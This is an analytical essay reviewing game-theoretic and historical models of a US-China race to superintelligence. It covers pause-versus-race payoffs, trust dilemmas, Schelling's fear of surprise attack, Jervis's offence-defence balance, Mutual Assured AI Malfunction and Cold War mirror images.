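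If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much as if its capability had risen by 0.15. State A's expected payoff is then

P(A wins) × [s(A) − (1 − s(A))C] + P(A loses) × [s(B)(1 − W) − (1 − s(B))C],

where s(A) and s(B) are the two safety levels.

Suppose two equally capable states (Δ = 0) are in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1 and C = 2. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If state A races while state B pauses, A's chance of winning rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82 per cent. But the risk of losing control reduces the value of winning to 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, so racing alone is worth 0.82 × 0.55 = 0.45. A would therefore rather pause if it is sure that B will. The table gives the results for this and three other values of C. Its last row uses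 the trust threshold from the models of reassurance to show how confident A must be that B will pause before pausing becomes A's better choice.

| A's payoff | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
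| Confidence in B that A needs | Never enough | 79% | 20% | None |

At C = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this world "preemption", and with these numbers it is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 2 and C = 5, the states are in the "trust" world, where they can settle on either a joint pause or a joint race. At C = 10, they are in "safe harmony", where racing is so dangerous that each state pauses even if the other races.

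The paper's appendix gives the exact boundaries. With B = (1 − s)/σ and q as a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, the state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

For equal states with the values above, the boundaries are 1.59 and 8.86. A smaller prize makes a pause easier, and reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first boundary from 1.59 to 0.81. More uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. With σ = 0.2 and W = 1, the first boundary is 0.76.

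The fourth world, "subversion", arises only when the capability gap is large. At C = 2 and Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a small lead can be worse than none, although they describe preemption as typical of states that are neck and neck. At C = 2, equal states are in a trust dilemma. If one has a lead of only 0.06, which gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the laggard will race even if the frontrunner pauses. The frontrunner knows this and races too. Trust between the two governments would not help, because the laggard prefers to race.

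The 15 per cent risk is a weak point in the model. It rests on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Those forecasts are about advanced AI in general, while the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. The "pause" is also only a temporary halt for safety work, after which one of the states still wins. If both pause, the payoff is 0.5 because each state has an even chance of eventual supremacy, so the model supports a delay more directly than a permanent ban.

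Nobody has measured C for any government either. Roussel and colleagues point to signs that the perceived cost is rising. For example, in 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. Both show concern, but not how a government would weigh losing control of AI against losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

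### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, as that case assumes, a rival has reason to consider a preventive attack. A system that could defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government. The race is therefore a trust dilemma, in which a state that mainly wants to survive should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence and should race only if it expects others to.

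How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on how dangerous it thinks its own project is, and the threshold differs greatly between two examples in the paper. In the first, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, but its argument works only with this order.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. In the second example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. Building is therefore the safer choice, and the United States would have to be at least 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint before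 it held back.

In other models, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a short passage of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu define a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. Suppose a cautious programme produces 1 unit of capability and a fast one produces 2, and ψ = 1.5. A country's security is then 0.5 if it races alone, −0.5 if both countries are cautious, −1 if both race and −2 if only its rival races. Racing adds one unit of security whatever the rival does, so a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

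Catalini and colleagues include no term for catastrophe in their formula. They reason that the risk of domination is immediate, while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. That may well describe how some governments think, but omitting the term assumes from the start that fear of losing control does not affect the decision.

A RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses one model that can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game. Two equal countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If one country accelerates alone, the other's chance of being first drops from 0.5 to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore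 gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 2. If the cost c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 3, restraint becomes possible, and the trust threshold is the gain divided by the cost, or 67 per cent. If c is 10, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that the more dangerous a race is, the less certain each side needs to be of the other.

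The two readings therefore differ on whether a state would see the danger it adds by racing as worse than the advantage it would gain. Game theory cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how likely racing is to end in disaster, how bad the disaster would be, and whether leaders believe it is that likely and that bad.

In the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, winning is worth W and doom is worth −D, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. Racing against a rival that has paused is then worthwhile only if the probability of doom is below W / (W + D), which is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI cannot be like nuclear deterrence because nobody can retaliate against a rival's aligned superintelligence, so restraint makes sense only if doom is much more likely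 than not.

How bad it would be to lose does not affect this boundary, as the post points out. But it does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too. Suppose the probability of doom is 20 per cent and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the state needs to be 44 per cent confident. If losing is as bad as doom, it needs to be 80 per cent confident. Ash's worry about being defenceless is therefore a good reason to demand strong assurances, even though it does not turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

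Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion even though catastrophe is in his payoffs. He compares the state that deploys AGI first with the one that comes second. If π is the probability that the AGI is safe, V its value, D the cost of catastrophe and I the cost of the investment, a winner-takes-all race gives

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

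The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. With π = 0.8 and I = 1, leading is better whenever V is above 1.25, however large D is. But if D = 20, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 6.25 the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect a net loss. Raising D to 100 moves the top of the region to 26.25.

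The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody is about to deploy. The follower runs the same risk as the leader because the leader has gone ahead. If neither state deployed, there would be no catastrophe term, and inside the suicide region both would be better off. Tan says that he models a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default, while Abraham and her co-authors model the choice before the race starts. Tan's result is close to that of a trust dilemma in which trust has fallen to zero, because a state that believes its rival will deploy in any case has no reason to be deterred by a shared disaster.

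Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also affect whether countries race. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If caution earns more than acceleration during this period, long timelines favour restraint. With the numbers above and c = 1, a country that would race in the one-off game will instead hold back alongside its rival if caution earns it 0.2 more per round and the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 17 per cent.

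The effect reverses if accelerating earns more before AGI arrives, as it might for countries whose companies sell each new model. With c = 3 and an extra 0.2 per round from accelerating, the countries can sustain restraint only if the chance of AGI in each round is above about 17 per cent. Below that, the extra income outweighs a danger that may be many rounds away. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends RAND's work by letting existential and systemic risks accumulate, and finds that this too could create conditions for cooperation.

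### When states misjudge each other

In most of these models, both states hold the same correct beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the benefits and risks the same way, and they list the omission of differing perceptions as a limitation. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact that both states know. They expect that different beliefs about C would matter, but leave the question to later work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams may not know each other's capabilities, but they still know how much they dislike each other.

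Each state may instead have its own C and have to guess the other's. The table uses the formulas of Roussel and his co-authors for two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. A state with C = 3 worries about losing control and would pause if it trusted its rival, while a state with C = 1 would always race.

| A's real C | B's real C | What they believe about each other | Result | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
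|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Both are right | Both can pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | Each thinks the other's C is 1 | Both race | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 3 | Both are right | Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 3 | B thinks A's C is 3 and trusts A to pause | A races, B pauses | 0.57 | −0.19 |

The second row shows a perceptual dilemma, in which two worried states each believe the other is reckless. Neither will discover its mistake by watching the other, because a worried state that expects a race behaves just like a reckless one. In the last row, B makes the opposite mistake. It believes A has a fear that A does not have, and does worse than if it had raced.

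Such mistakes change the outcome only when C is between 1.59 and 8.86. A state with a lower C races even if it is sure that its rival will pause, and a state with a higher C pauses even if it expects its rival to race. To pause, a state with C = 3 needs to be 48 per cent confident that its rival will too. It may be less confident than that even if it knows that its rival is also worried, because a well-meaning rival may still race out of fear, as in the models of reassurance. Each state therefore needs to recognize the other's fear and to believe that the other recognizes its own.

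Misjudging who is ahead can also start a race. At C = 2, two equal states could agree to pause. But if each overrates its rival and puts its own chance of winning at 35 per cent, each will race even if it is sure the other will pause. Roussel and his co-authors conjecture that more uncertainty about the gap between states would make a moratorium easier. That may hold for states that are unsure who is ahead, but not for states that both believe they are losing.

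Tan describes another mistake, "benevolent preemption", in which each side believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's and that it must win to prevent a catastrophe. At most one side can be right about whose safety work is better. Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies, but governments could reason the same way. He leaves it out of his equations. If they included it, the catastrophe terms would no longer cancel, and a state would gain an extra (π(self) − π(rival)) × D by going first. A state that thinks its own AGI would be 90 per cent safe and its rival's only 60 per cent safe would therefore expect to gain an extra 0.3 × D. This gain grows with D, so the more a state fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to race.

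## When do reciprocal fears escalate, and when do they stay contained?

A state that fears its rival can race, wait, defend itself or attack. Some rivals have feared each other for decades without fighting, while others have gone to war within weeks of a crisis. Jervis attributed much of this difference to two features of the weapons available to them.

### Jervis's four worlds

Whether reciprocal fears escalate depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. If state A can offset each dollar that state B spends on attacking forces with fifty cents of defences, the arms race will level off, as it does in Richardson's model when reactions are weak. The balance also affects crises, because if whoever strikes first gains a great deal, even a state that only wants to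 be left alone has a reason not to wait.

Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between offence and defence, and they can be wrong. In 1914, European generals expected quick victories for whoever moved first, largely because Bismarck's wars had been short, with limited losses. The armies therefore hurried to mobilize, but trenches and machine guns soon proved the generals wrong. The admirals knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbour, so their navies prepared to defend themselves.

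The other feature is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Forts cannot invade another country, although they can free their owner to attack elsewhere. When the two kinds of preparation look different, peaceful states can recognize each other by what they buy, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. The United States and Japan came close to this in 1922. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. Each could then protect its home waters, but neither could easily attack the other across the ocean.

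Jervis combined the two features into four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides can be safe if neither demands too much |
| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

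He thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. He believed that in most periods, offensive and defensive preparations have looked alike but defence has been stronger. Nuclear weapons can have the same effect as strong defences, even though nobody can defend a city against them. If each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to match every missile the other builds.

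Rosato rejects this approach in favour of structural realism, which explains states' behaviour by the absence of any authority above them. He holds that the security dilemma almost always makes great powers compete. But competition can take very different forms. Britain and Germany competed before 1914, as did the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945, yet only the first rivalry ended in a general war. Even if Rosato is right, Jervis's variables may help explain this difference.

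### Which world does AI create?

It is hard to tell defensive AI from offensive AI. In the collection published by Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often work the same way. To check compliance with an arms agreement, inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Miles Brundage is more hopeful about tracking chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But inspectors can't tell from a count of chips what a data centre is computing or who controls it, since one country may operate a data centre in another. They would also miss algorithmic discoveries that let a state do more with the same chips.

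There is much more disagreement about whether AI favours attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe several ways it might. An AI-enabled cyberweapon could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. Better detection could reveal the positions of missile submarines and mobile launchers, and better missile defence could block retaliation. They also think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism.

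In the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon thinks a state with nuclear weapons would remain very dangerous to invade. A disarming strike would have to succeed the first time, without a realistic test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle a bomb into an enemy city. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also doubts that swarms of miniature drones could block every missile launcher, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive.

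These views are partly compatible. Fearon himself expects AI to make it easier for small groups to obtain biological and chemical weapons. That would favour attackers, but it would not allow one great power to disarm another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that espionage might make any lead short-lived (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

AI therefore belongs in the row where preparations look alike. As long as nuclear retaliation remains reliable, two nuclear powers developing AI are probably in the safer of that row's two worlds. But if their leaders came to believe AI would soon make retaliation impossible, they could behave as if they were in the doubly dangerous one. Karl Mueller similarly argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

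### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether mutual fear could turn a small temptation to strike into a large one, even if both sides were rational. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same about him.

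The version in Schelling (1980) puts numbers on the problem. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Both sides therefore like peace best. But there is some probability P that a side will attack even though it should not, perhaps by mistake or because it secretly prefers war. If A waits, it can expect

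(1 − P) × 1 − P × 0.5,

and if it attacks, it can expect

(1 − P) × 0.5.

Waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5. If P is 0.2 for both sides, each waits.

Fear does not grow step by step in this model. Thinking about the other side's thoughts adds to the danger only if the original danger is already enough to cause a war by itself. Both sides know P, so both can see whether it is high enough to make attacking worthwhile. If it is too low for either of them, neither has a reason to strike out of fear, and both know this. If P is 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, A attacks in self-defense, B foresees it, and both attack.

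The larger the first-strike advantage, the lower the probability of an enemy attack at which striking first becomes better than waiting. If a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, waiting is better when P, the probability that the other side attacks, is below 1 − h.

| Value of a surprise attack, if peace is worth 1 | Chance of attack at which waiting stops being better |
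|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

If surprise succeeds only half the time and an attack without surprise gains nothing, the threshold at h = 0.9 rises from 10 to 55 per cent. A state can therefore benefit from being visibly bad at surprising its rival. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

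Fear multiplies if each side responds to danger by becoming more likely to shoot, rather than by deciding whether to shoot. Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of shooting, and becomes 0.8 percentage points more likely to shoot for every percentage point of the other's chance of shooting. Both chances rise until they reach 25 per cent. Schelling called this a model of nervousness, and its mathematics is close to Richardson's.

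He then showed that calm governments could behave the same way if they relied on imperfect warning systems. An operator might mistake an incoming bomber for a seagull and fail to respond, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and risk starting a war. With a given system, a government can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If A becomes more afraid of an attack, it will accept weaker evidence that one is under way. This makes A more likely to attack by mistake, so B has reason to accept weaker evidence too. Both end up less safe than if they had kept requiring stronger evidence.

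An intelligence agency watching a rival's AI programme would face the same trade-off. If it demanded strong evidence that the rival was close to superintelligence, it might notice too late, but if it accepted weak evidence, it might recommend attacking an ordinary commercial project.

Schelling's result that fear does not multiply also depends on both sides knowing P. Baliga and Sjöström later showed that fear can spread between calculating states when neither knows how willing the other is to arm. This seems closer to the position of governments that must guess each other's plans for AI.

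### Why a promise from a rising state may not be enough

Schelling's players fear an immediate attack. A state may also attack because it expects its rival to be much stronger later, even if it thinks the rival is peaceful now. International relations scholars call this a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger.

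Suppose that A and B are dividing something worth 1 unit a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 1 unit in the war. War is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units to B. Both would do better by splitting the ten units equally. But A expects its AI to give it a 95 per cent chance of winning a war from next year onwards. A war over the remaining nine units would then be worth 0.05 × 9 − 1 = −0.55 units to B, so B's threat to fight would be empty and A could keep everything. The most A can give B now is the first year's unit, which is less than the 4 units B expects from fighting. B therefore attacks, even if A sincerely promises it half.

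A smaller shift in power removes the problem. If A's chance of winning will rise only to 55 per cent, B's option of fighting later is worth about 3.05 units. Added to the first year's unit, this slightly exceeds the value of war now. A more destructive war also removes the problem. If fighting takes 6 units from each side, B would rather lose everything than fight, unless it thinks domination would be worse than the war.

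Hendrycks and colleagues give two historical examples of the temptation to attack a rising rival preventively. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack. Fear of a rising rival can therefore lead people to consider a preventive attack, but a government can also consider one and then accept the rival's rise.

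The commitment problem could be unusually severe with superintelligence. Delaney finds it hard to imagine the United States binding itself in advance, because international pressure would no longer work on a country with a decisive strategic advantage. He suggests that the country could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block the creation of any AI without this safeguard, but he doubts that it would accept such a strict limit. Rendall and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that AGI could help states make binding commitments, but B would still have to believe that A could not remove the restriction later.

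### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of preventive attack could restrain an AI race. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop it, because the AI might give that state power over them or might escape control and endanger everyone. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage its project has less reason to start it.

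Rivals could begin with espionage and then move to covert sabotage, for example by corrupting training data or degrading a training run. If this failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and the last step would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default, because data centres are so vulnerable. States cannot currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, would raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

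The proposal assumes that rival states see the same threat in each other's AI projects. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that introduces MAIM to general readers, argues that if Beijing were about to achieve superintelligence, Washington might rationally threaten to sabotage Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might react similarly to an American project. This role reversal shows that the American fear would be understandable in Beijing or Moscow, but not that leaders there expect the same things from AI or would take the same risks.

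MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what triggers a response. In nuclear deterrence, the victim retaliates after an unmistakable strike, whereas under MAIM a state would have to act against a project that might become dangerous later. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that the standoff would need maintenance. Among other things, they want rivals to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, leave them unfortified and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

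### Could sabotage keep the peace?

A state's threat to stop a rival's dangerous AI project works only if the state can recognize the project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sufficient visibility on each side and sufficient ability to carry out sabotage as conditions of stability. Delaney sees no clear point at which AI becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack. Even the automation of AI research happens gradually, so the United States could expand its training runs in steps each too small to provoke China.

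Delaney also answers this objection. A threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. NATO has no precise rule for shooting down Russian aircraft that enter its airspace, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure nothing would happen. Ambiguity may therefore make a state more cautious, but it also leaves more room for error, because one side may think it is still well short of the line when the other has decided to attack.

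Another difficulty is that the victim of an attack may not know whom to punish. A missile strike would be obvious, but Mueller notes that an attacker could hide its part in a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Hendrycks and colleagues regard secrecy partly as an advantage, because training runs often go wrong and an attacker could disguise sabotage as an ordinary fault. But a government could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage, but this is hard to combine with attacks that look like accidents.

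If the victim does identify the attacker, it may retaliate, and that risk could deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Delaney expects China to worry that an attack on American soil would lead to a wider war, especially if the United States had promised a severe response. A state could also protect its project by spreading training over many sites or moving it underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A frightened rival would then have to choose between a major attack and none.

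Experts differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals would sabotage any serious bid for dominance. Delaney divides their argument into three steps and gives his own estimate for each, with the United States in the lead:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70 per cent.
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months: about 60 per cent.
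- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60 per cent.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The first two give 42 per cent, but this is not the chance of war, because the action could consist entirely of cyberattacks. The overall result depends heavily on the inputs. It would be 12.5 per cent if each step had a 50 per cent chance and about 51 per cent if each had an 80 per cent chance. Delaney's figures are personal judgements, useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

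Rendall and colleagues find reasons to doubt the first two steps. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

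In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out variables that make preventive war more or less likely. They consider two motives for war, denying a rival the advantages of AGI and securing those advantages for oneself. MAIM addresses only the first motive. A state that sabotaged its rival and then continued its own project would look like an aggressor, whatever it said about safety. Delaney therefore expects that China would have to limit its own programme too if it wanted the United States to back down.

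The dispute over Taiwan could make an attack more likely. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less extraordinary if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as a basis for stability and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

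### Do arms races lead to war?

No states have completed a race to superintelligence, so the statistical evidence comes from conventional and nuclear rivals. That evidence is mixed even on whether states respond to each other's military spending. The economists Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith fitted Richardson's equations to two pairs of rivals and found that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's spending, but found little sign that Greece and Turkey did.

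Studies have also disagreed about whether arms races end in war. In a 1979 article, Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre applied to AI, examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with a different measure of arms races.

| | Disputes with an arms race that ended in war | Disputes without one that ended in war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
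| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the gap comes from how Wallace and Diehl counted wars. Wallace treated each pair of opponents in a world war as a separate case, so a few large wars supplied many of his 23 cases. Diehl combined these pairs. He still found that war was more common after an arms race, but the difference was much smaller and rested on only three of his 13 wars. The other ten broke out without a mutual build-up.

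Long-standing hostility could also cause both the arms race and the war. In their 2005 article *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison allowed for this by comparing only states that were already strategic rivals. Rivals in an arms race were still more likely than other rivals to have military disputes and to go to war. This makes it less likely that rivalry alone explains the connection, but it does not prove that the arms caused the wars, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm.

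These studies measure arms races by military spending or the size of armed forces, so they provide little evidence about spending on AI, which is mostly private. They do suggest that an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The circumstances of an AI race may therefore matter more than whether it counts as an arms race.

### The conditions that matter most for AI

Near parity is dangerous mainly when rivals think a small lead could suddenly grow. In Roussel and colleagues' model, rivals that are close in capability are the most tempted to race. But Delaney points out that China would have little reason to fear domination if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's. A small lead could grow suddenly through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If this made progress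 ten times as fast, a state that started six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress, at the old speed, before the rival began.

As in Schelling's model, the more rivals expect to gain from being first, the less suspicion it takes for their fears to escalate. Fearon argues that AI will not overcome nuclear deterrence. If leaders believed this, they would expect to gain less from being first, which could reduce the danger even if their opinions of each other stayed the same.

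Two rival governments may find it hard to judge which of them would win a war, because AI capabilities are difficult to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Each government could therefore conclude that it would win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already damaged its systems.

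Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, considers a long period of such uncertainty more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because rivals would share an understanding of the risks. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also requires the race to be transparent, but competition gives both sides reasons to hide what they can do.

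A short warning time can have opposite effects on preventive attacks and on crises. If AI advanced from human level to superintelligence within days, a rival might not notice in time to attack. If the change took many years, the rival might catch up and would have less to fear. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to respond, so a preventive attack may be most tempting at this intermediate speed.

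Once a crisis has begun, having less time to decide makes it more dangerous. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers kept Cold War proxy conflicts from becoming direct wars partly because their leaders had hours to decide, and they expect AI to shorten that time. A government with only minutes to respond to a false warning has less chance to discover that it is false.

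## Do rival states perceive threats from each other symmetrically?

Formal models usually assume that rival states have the same fears, or fears that differ only in intensity. Research on real rivals, most of it about the Cold War, only partly supports this. Americans and Soviets accused each other of much the same things, but there is little evidence that they were equally afraid. Some experiments suggest that the stronger side may be more fearful.

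### Mirror images in the Cold War

Urie Bronfenbrenner, whose 1961 article made the term "mirror image" well known, was an American psychologist born in Moscow. He visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960 and, because he spoke Russian, could talk without an interpreter to people he met in parks, shops and restaurants. Their picture of the United States closely resembled the American picture of the Soviet Union. On each side, people believed that:

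- the other country was the aggressor
- its government exploited and deceived its people
- most of those people did not really support their government
- nobody could trust it
- its policy verged on madness.

Bronfenbrenner also described how Americans could see the same thing differently depending on which country it belonged to. A colleague showed American schoolchildren photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees and asked why the trees were there. Some children thought they were there to hide what was going on beyond the road or to make work for prisoners. The children said that trees beside American roads gave shade or kept the dust down.

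This is weak evidence by modern standards. Bronfenbrenner had no sample and no questionnaire, and he compared what he heard with his own knowledge of American opinion. A U.S. State Department report on conversations at a later American exhibition in the Soviet Union notes that Soviet visitors were not always candid, that the more activist ones were more likely to start a conversation, and that the guides did not conduct structured interviews. These problems affect Bronfenbrenner's method too. His conversations show that some Soviet citizens held these views, but not how many did, or whether their leaders agreed.

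In *Perceived Images* (1986), the political scientist Daniel Frei used a single checklist of themes to analyse official Soviet and American documents, mostly from the previous five years, and interviewed officials in Moscow and Washington. The two governments made largely the same accusations against each other. Each thought the other wanted to dominate the world, was planning a nuclear first strike and did not keep to its agreements. Each also thought the other would sign a serious arms treaty only under pressure, so both concluded that they should negotiate from strength.

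Besides mirror images, Frei found what he calls "double-think", in which both sides agree that they are doing the same thing but judge it differently. For example, each government said it sent its own navy to distant regions to protect its friends, but described the other's naval deployments as imperialism.

These beliefs were also hard to disprove. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union when it had nuclear superiority, but Soviet officials credited this to Soviet resistance rather than peaceful American intentions. American officials similarly assumed that the Soviet Union would exploit any opportunity unless stopped, so they took Soviet restraint only as evidence that American policy was working.

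The two governments differed more in what they expected from the future. Both thought power was shifting towards the Soviet Union. In its documents, Moscow welcomed this as the course of history but feared that a declining capitalist world might resist it by force. Washington feared the shift itself, and American documents described a lost margin of superiority and a growing number of "windows of vulnerability".

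American and Soviet officials also differed in how far they recognized each other's fear. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union was motivated partly by an obsession with security, though they thought ideology motivated it too. Soviet officials treated the "Soviet threat" mainly as a lie that big business used to justify military spending. When they did see real fear in the West, they attributed it to the decay of Western society. Both governments explained the other's weapons by its character and their own by their circumstances.

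Frei's method may make the two sides look more alike than they were. He lists 28 patterns of thought that he found on both sides and omits many that he found on only one. He also relied on public statements, and noted that governments have more room to cooperate in practice than such statements suggest. He thought that hostile images came from a real conflict of interests, not mere misunderstanding, and that they then made the conflict worse.

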